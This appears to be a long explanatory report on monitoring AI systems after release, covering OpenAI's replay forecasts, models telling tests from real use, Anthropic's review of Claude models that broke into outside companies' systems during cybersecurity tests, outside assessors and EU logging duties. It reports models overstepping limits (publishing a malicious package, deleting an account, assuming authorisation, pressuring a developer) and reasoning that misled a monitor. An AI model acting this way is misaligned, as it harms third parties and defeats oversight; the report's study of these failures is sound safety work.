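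A simple alternative to replay is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted the rate of misbehaviour more accurately than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but was no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the large changes because they matter most for a release decision. However, assuming no change is bound to give poor predictions where the rate changed a lot, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

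OpenAI's usual tests are a more demanding comparison. They consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI warns that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Over three releases, there were 13 large changes in the rate of forbidden content. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the usual tests 7. When small changes are included, replay was correct for 20 of 27 and the usual tests for 16.

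The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table also replaced an earlier set that OpenAI registered before release. The researchers improved their simulation after registering the first set, then registered the new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before they first looked at the results. The original forecasts beat estimates from the usual tests in 7 of 9 categories, but an advantage that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Replay therefore looks better than the usual tests at predicting rates, but one properly timed forecast of a new model would be stronger evidence than all the retrospective ones.

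To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use, but the replayed rates differed, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect it arose because they ran the model through different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. Without the mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

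Agents are harder to simulate. One run may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm OpenAI wants to predict. The company therefore had another model imitate the tools. That model could consult the original trace, a copy of the code from that time, earlier tool responses and read-only connections to real services.

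A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared real and imitated runs. It mistook the imitated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, about the rate expected from guessing. The test used only runs by OpenAI's employees for which a complete copy of the code existed, so it provides little evidence about agents that book travel or handle customers' accounts. Using about 120,000 such runs, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

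Outside auditors have no access to these logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. An auditor could use this method to look for large problems, but not to check a company's claim that a rate had fallen by a third.

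### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, which can make a good test result misleading. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

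Williams and colleagues studied whether replayed conversations avoid this problem. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. They also had a monitor read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while producing the replies and look for statements that its alignment was being tested or thoughts about how people might check its work.

| Source of transcript | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
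|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means covertly working against the developers' aims, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The model recognised tests mainly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Real messages contain fewer of these clues because nobody wrote them as a test. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or people informally trying out what it could do.

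However, in these replays GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and might notice the change of style. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like a transcript seemed. Regenerating the last few messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which OpenAI does. The effect is a greater concern for an auditor who replays old ChatGPT conversations with another company's model.

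A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which explicit reasoning about being in a test reduced covert misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning increased it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites a study in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on models' behaviour. The effect may well depend on the model and the test, so a developer cannot assume it is small.

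A developer also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of every model it examined distinguished tests from real use, though models seldom put this into words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being in a test about as often during safety evaluations as in real use, except on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The report rightly warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Replay removes many of the clues that would reveal a test, so it helps whether or not the model would have mentioned them.

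### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations could occur every day in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks without waiting for a failure. Because a model's answers vary, it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a query it normally refuses. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it will show the harmful behaviour. A developer can estimate this by sending the model the same query many times, or sometimes by directly calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.

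Most queries have an extremely low elicitation probability, and the danger comes from the few with the highest. As people send more queries, the worst one is likely to be more dangerous. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the probability for the worst of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory which implies that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

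Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the tenth worst, which represents the top one in 100, has 0.001%. The values of −ln *p* are 9.2 and 11.5, so the factor is 9.2/11.5 = 0.8. The developer can use this factor to extend the series to rarer queries.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
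| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 7.4 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.9 | 0.28% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 4.7 | 0.90% |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. But among a million queries, the worst one would get a harmful answer about once in 110 attempts. Someone who sent that query 100 times would have about a 60% chance of getting a harmful answer. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest results instead of only two.

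Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, that share fell to 72%, and some of the remaining forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the most dangerous errors because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

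A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a failure is likely to happen once a century or once a week. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, so the true risk could be higher than the forecast. The researchers suggest that developers take test queries from past usage, which would make the queries more realistic but would not remove this problem.

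### What the logs leave out

Many conversations never enter these analyses. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. Williams and colleagues left out business customers too, along with users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies in the 70% of traffic that a company studies, and in 50 of every 100,000 in the rest. The true overall rate is

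0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 50 = 22 per 100,000.

The company could forecast a rate of 10, measure 10 after release and conclude that its method was perfect. The measurement would not reveal the error because it would leave out the same conversations as the forecast. A company with many business customers would need separate evidence about them, perhaps from customers who agree to share a sample.

Mistakes by automated graders can go unnoticed in the check in the same way, because OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half of all lies about tool results both times, the two rates will still agree. Even a very accurate grader can produce misleading figures when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 replies contain a lie. The grader catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 honest replies, or about ten replies, so it reports 19 lies. If a new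 model halves the number of lies, the grader reports 14.5 on average, a fall of only 24%. To correct such figures, people need to check a random sample of the replies the grader flagged and a much larger sample of those it did not.

Graders that look for deception also depend on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of lying could then fall even if the model lied just as often.

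Old conversations are a poor guide to new uses. Once a model can operate a computer, users will make requests that appear in no earlier log. After Claude gained this ability in October 2024, Anthropic used Clio to search computer-use conversations for problems it had not foreseen. Replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would react to the new model's answer. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating more turns, but a behavior such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update might do most of its harm over a long conversation.

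Privacy limits all of these methods, because the details that identify a person are often the details an investigator needs. A developer cannot replay the conversation about the mould letter from Clio's summary, which does not contain the woman's messages. To replay it, the developer has to keep most of the text, and removing her name may not protect her identity if she describes her job, her illness and her street. Clio's designers accept that its privacy protections can hide important groups of conversations, and that it cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse.

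A company could reduce this conflict by giving people different levels of access. Most analysts need only descriptions of groups of conversations, while a few authorised investigators could open individual conversations when there is evidence of serious harm. Outside auditors could write their own graders, have the company run them on its private logs, and receive only the counts. The auditors would still have to trust the company to use the right logs, but they would not depend on its choice of what to count.

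## Searching agent transcripts for incidents nobody had noticed

An AI agent's transcript can hold evidence of a serious failure for months before anyone reads it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed at the time, and neither had the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached.

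### Three incidents, and a fourth from January

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into an invented company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and did not state which systems were off limits. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

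Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, they had found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic published the account on 30 July.

To work that quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident.

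| Model | Runs | What happened | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained control of an outside party's system and read one person's details | August |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took data from a real company whose name resembled the invented target's; at least one run deleted a user's account | July |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | July |
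| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped | July |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

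Using two stages saves money and limits false alarms. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, people would have to read about 920 false alarms if it reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, and about 48,100 if it reviewed all 481 million. But Claude never sees incidents that the first stage discards. If the first stage keeps 95% of incidents and Claude recognises 90% of those, the search finds 85.5% of all incidents (0.95 × 0.90).

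### Two ways to miss an incident

A search can miss an incident because the transcript was never included, a failure of coverage that happened in July with the incident from January. It can also miss an incident in a transcript that was included. This is a failure of recall, which here means the share of incidents in the searched transcripts that the search finds.

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, searches 80,000 of them and finds 12 real incidents. To measure recall, staff also mix in 40 transcripts of staged incidents, and the search finds 30 of them, or 75%.

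| Estimate (invented) | Calculation | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | | 12 |
| In the transcripts searched | 12 ÷ 0.75 | 16 |
| In all transcripts | 16 ÷ 0.80 | 20 |

The company has therefore missed about eight incidents, four in the 20,000 transcripts it has not searched and four that its search overlooked. Searching the remaining transcripts in the same way would find about three more. To find the four that the search overlooked, the company would need a better search of the transcripts it has already examined.

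The last line of the table depends on the assumption that incidents are as common in the unsearched transcripts as in the others. If the 20,000 unsearched transcripts came from an older test environment with weaker barriers, where incidents were three times as common, they would contain 12 incidents and the total would be 28. Staff can use staged incidents to help estimate recall, but not to estimate how many incidents are in transcripts that nobody searched.

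Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence of good recall. But a search with 47% recall would have a 5% chance of finding all four, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. At that recall, finding four incidents would suggest a total of eight or nine. The known incidents were also an easy test, because earlier scans had already found them all.

A monitor's recall can vary greatly between incidents, as Anthropic found when it tested its existing monitors on the three incidents found in July. One monitor, which examines transcripts after a run has finished, would have caught the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model, but it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which had misled the monitor, it flagged about 50%. A second monitor, which Claude Code uses to decide whether an action can proceed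 without a person's approval, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Each monitor was weak on an incident that the other would have caught, so there is good reason to use monitors that work differently.

Anthropic has also built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It reliably catches the behaviour in the known incidents, but Anthropic developed it in response to incidents of this kind, so they are a weak test of whether it would catch something new.

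Live monitoring can also have gaps in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not check contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Even a classifier with perfect recall would not have flagged any of those chats.

### How the diagnosis changed

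In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude repeatedly wrote that the systems it reached were part of a simulation. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest, the internal research model, stopped. Anthropic found this pattern hopeful but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

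By 31 August, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it called the two model problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone.

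The new diagnosis came from experiments that tested those statements. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each response that the model had received from other software during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted that evidence differently during its task.

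Researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 had acted harmfully because it mistook the internet for a simulation. They edited the transcript shortly before a harmful action to include better evidence that the internet was real, then reran the model from that point. If the model went ahead only because of its mistaken belief, this evidence should have stopped it. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, the evidence raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. However, it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the evidence.

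Only an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity made it more likely to keep going.

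The same method suggested a different explanation for Opus 4.7, which acted against the real company in 69% of reruns from the unedited transcript.

| Information added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

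Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, but it wrongly assumed that it had permission and almost never questioned this. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

The reruns also weakened July's encouraging pattern. The internal research model had stopped after recognising a real company, but when rerun from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of all runs would continue for more than about 120 actions. Anthropic warns that the decisions may not be independent, in which case some runs might never stop.

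These experiments are stronger evidence than the models' explanations, but they have limits. The edited transcripts contained the models' earlier actions, which may have encouraged further misbehaviour. AI graders classified most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It also used tools that interpret a model's internal activity. These gave weak signs that Mythos 5 was less certain than it claimed, but Anthropic does not regard those results as decisive.

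### Re-enacting the incidents with newer models

Old transcripts cannot show how a newer model would behave in the same situation, so Anthropic re-created parts of the incidents in simulation. One scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Another was a programming task that it could complete only by testing or crossing the limits of its environment.

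| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the environment more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 behaved worst in every re-enactment. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less willing than Mythos 5 to take harmful actions. A third scenario imitated part of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that training can make such attacks more likely.

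The percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often a real user's task would be impossible in the same way. In the capture-the-flag exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, because the exercise was a re-enactment, so it remains unclear what they would do if they wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet.

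The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had seen similar behaviour. In August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models do better because of their training or because they recognise tests. Simulation results cannot resolve this disagreement, because newer models would be expected to behave well in a simulation under either explanation.

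### Tracing the behaviour back to training

Anthropic also searched its development records for a cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that had become impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The other was trained without those tasks, which staff suspected of making the model lazy, and with some changes to the rewards. This second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

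After the incidents, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale of 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where 10 is the worst, this copy's median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. Much like OpenAI with GPT-4o, it had to choose between going with a version that people preferred and acting on a weak sign that something was wrong. The small difference in the original tests still would not have justified a confident prediction, but it became more informative once Anthropic could compare it with the incident transcripts and the later experiment.

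The experiment does not fully explain the behaviour. During training, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of episodes by writing that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes involved tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

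### Smaller incidents and late discovery

The finding that the wider search revealed no other cases of similar severity does not mean that Claude did nothing else wrong. On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
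- reaching data that required a token or a fee;
- getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had minimal impact. The cases are still useful evidence, because minor actions of this kind are probably more common than serious ones and may reveal a weakness before it causes much harm.

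The sooner someone finds these incidents, the more useful they are as warnings. A website's owner may be able to cancel a wrongly submitted form the next day, but after several months may already have acted on it. The dates of the four cybersecurity incidents show how long discovery can take.

| | Happened | Found | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents in the first review | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
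| Incident involving Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 9 September |

The January run reached the internet through the same open route that the internal research model later used. If Anthropic had found the incident within a few weeks and closed that route, it could have prevented at least one of the later break-ins.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to end the exercise. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and the model tried seven more times. An alert for repeated failed attempts to stop might have led staff to this transcript without requiring anyone to judge the model's intentions or work out which systems were real. It would not have found the other incidents, in which the models kept trying to complete their tasks.

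### METR's proposal for outside assessors

A company that searches its own transcripts chooses which ones to include, what counts as an incident and what to publish. In October 2026, METR proposed a procedure for outside assessors in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Assessors would first survey a model's misbehaviour during training, testing and use inside the company, then ask whether that record understates the risk.

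The survey would combine evidence that companies often keep apart, such as records of a shortcut during training, a break-in during a test and an unwanted action in an employee's project. Judging whether the survey understates the problem is harder, because assessors would need to know which transcripts the company had left out, how often its monitors missed staged incidents, and whether the model could tell that it was being observed. Records are also weaker evidence if the system being assessed could have altered them. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four incidents.

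How reliably staff notice incidents affects how much weight to give a company's claim that it knows of no serious problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears across many situations and remains unknown. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models and on Anthropic's own alignment assessment. Experience is good evidence only if staff would have noticed the problem, and they overlooked the January break-in for seven months. That makes an absence of reports less reassuring, though it does not refute the claim, because Anthropic regards the incidents as severe examples of known problems.

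Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors need the same access as employees. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, points out that outside testers have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release, while the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's incidents support this argument because the models involved included an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model, which someone testing only finished products could not have examined.

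Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents gives METR's staff access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two organisations can agree to extend it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had also begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" for broader risk assessments.

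### Two reviews of one risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report under very different conditions. One covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the other covered the risk that AI would automate research and development. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

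| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| Use of those rights | No redactions | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

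Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after comments from Anthropic but kept their conclusions. This kind of review can show whether a company's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but is much less able to reveal missing evidence. A reviewer who had read only Anthropic's July account of 141,006 runs could have questioned the diagnosis but could not have known that the search had left out some transcripts.

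With deeper access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters even though both sides rated the immediate risk as low, because such a threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

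Assessors do not always need such deep access, because a careful reader can sometimes find a gap in an argument without seeing the underlying records. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the same section of the company's February report, using some non-public material. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low.

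METR learned more through deep access than it had in its lightweight review, but readers outside the two organisations also had to take more of its reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

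### Whether the assessors are independent

This kind of trust depends on who the assessors are. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and says it relies on donations. However, AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It still depends on them somewhat operationally, because losing this support would make its work harder.

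In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a regulator's power does not depend on the bank's consent.

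The objection about authority is hard to answer while access depends on voluntary agreements, since a company could end the arrangement if it expected an unwelcome finding. The concern about social ties is harder to assess. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. But friendly assessors might still interpret ambiguous evidence generously, and the redactions prevent others from checking whether they did.

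An assessor without legal powers can still improve the evidence. Anthropic found the omitted transcripts because it had to prepare records for METR, before METR had examined any of the incidents. To give METR a complete set, staff had to work out which transcripts existed, which they had not done correctly in the July search.

Using several assessors would make the findings depend less on any one group's judgement and friendships. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

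## European Union duties to keep logs and monitor AI after sale

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges some companies to keep records and show them to the authorities, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside assessors under agreements they can end. Most of the Act's record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, so nobody can yet judge how well they work.

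### The records behind a hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and an employer interviews everyone who scores above 70. The Act calls the software company the provider and the employer the deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a rule that treats a company as a provider if it gives an existing AI system a new, high-risk purpose. An employer that set up a general chatbot to rank applicants would probably take on the provider's duties under this rule.

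The records begin with training data. Under Article 10, the provider has to examine where the data came from, how people labelled them, what they are supposed to measure, and what gaps and biases they contain. If the provider trained its tool on past hiring decisions, it would have to write down its assumption that employers had hired the best applicants, which a reviewer could then challenge. A similar statement about the Epic Sepsis Model would have shown that its labels recorded when doctors acted.

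These notes form part of the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to write before sale and keep up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the intended purpose, the design, the training data and signed test reports. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so perhaps no outsider will read this documentation unless an authority asks for it. The employer receives only instructions for use, which include the tool's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

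Once the tool is in use, it must record events automatically. *Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives three purposes for these logs: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to support the provider's monitoring, and to help the deployer monitor the system. It specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, so the provider of a hiring tool must decide which events are relevant. It might record the tool's version, the application, the score and the recruiter's decision, or much less.

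Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the employer each to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Suppose the tool rejects a woman on 10 January, the employer deletes the log on 10 July, and she learns in September that the tool may have misread foreign qualifications. The technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years after the tool goes on sale, can still show how that version worked in general, but nothing would show how it scored her. The law also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so the employer has good reason to keep logs for as long as applicants can bring claims.

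Divided control of the logs can cause problems even before anyone deletes them. If the provider holds the tool's scores and the employer holds the recruiters' decisions, each needs the other's records to calculate how often recruiters overruled the tool.

Post-market monitoring should bring such records together. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, and to check whether the tool still meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says providers should use this experience to improve their systems and correct faults promptly. The provider depends heavily on employers, since only they know how the people they hired performed. Employers have to monitor the tool and pass on relevant information.

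Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, and less time for the most serious kinds. Discrimination is rarely apparent from one rejected application, so reporting it usually depends on monitoring that compares many applicants.

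| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including notes on training data | Provider | Ten years after the tool goes on sale | Authorities, on request |
| Automatic logs | Provider and employer, for the logs each controls | Six months | Authorities, on request |
| Monitoring plan | Provider, as part of the technical documentation | Ten years after the tool goes on sale | Authorities, on request |
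| Monitoring results | Provider | None in Article 72 | Authorities, where they need the results to check compliance |
| Serious-incident report | Provider and the authority that receives it | None in Article 73 | The authority |

Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can obtain these records through the market surveillance authority. The rejected applicant has no right to them under the Act, although data-protection law lets her request her own personal data. The employer must tell her that it uses the tool. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, she can also complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of the decision. For most of these rules, a company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

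### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the new dates. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows how they fit with the rest of the Act.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
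| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for hiring tools and other systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use, including older ones |

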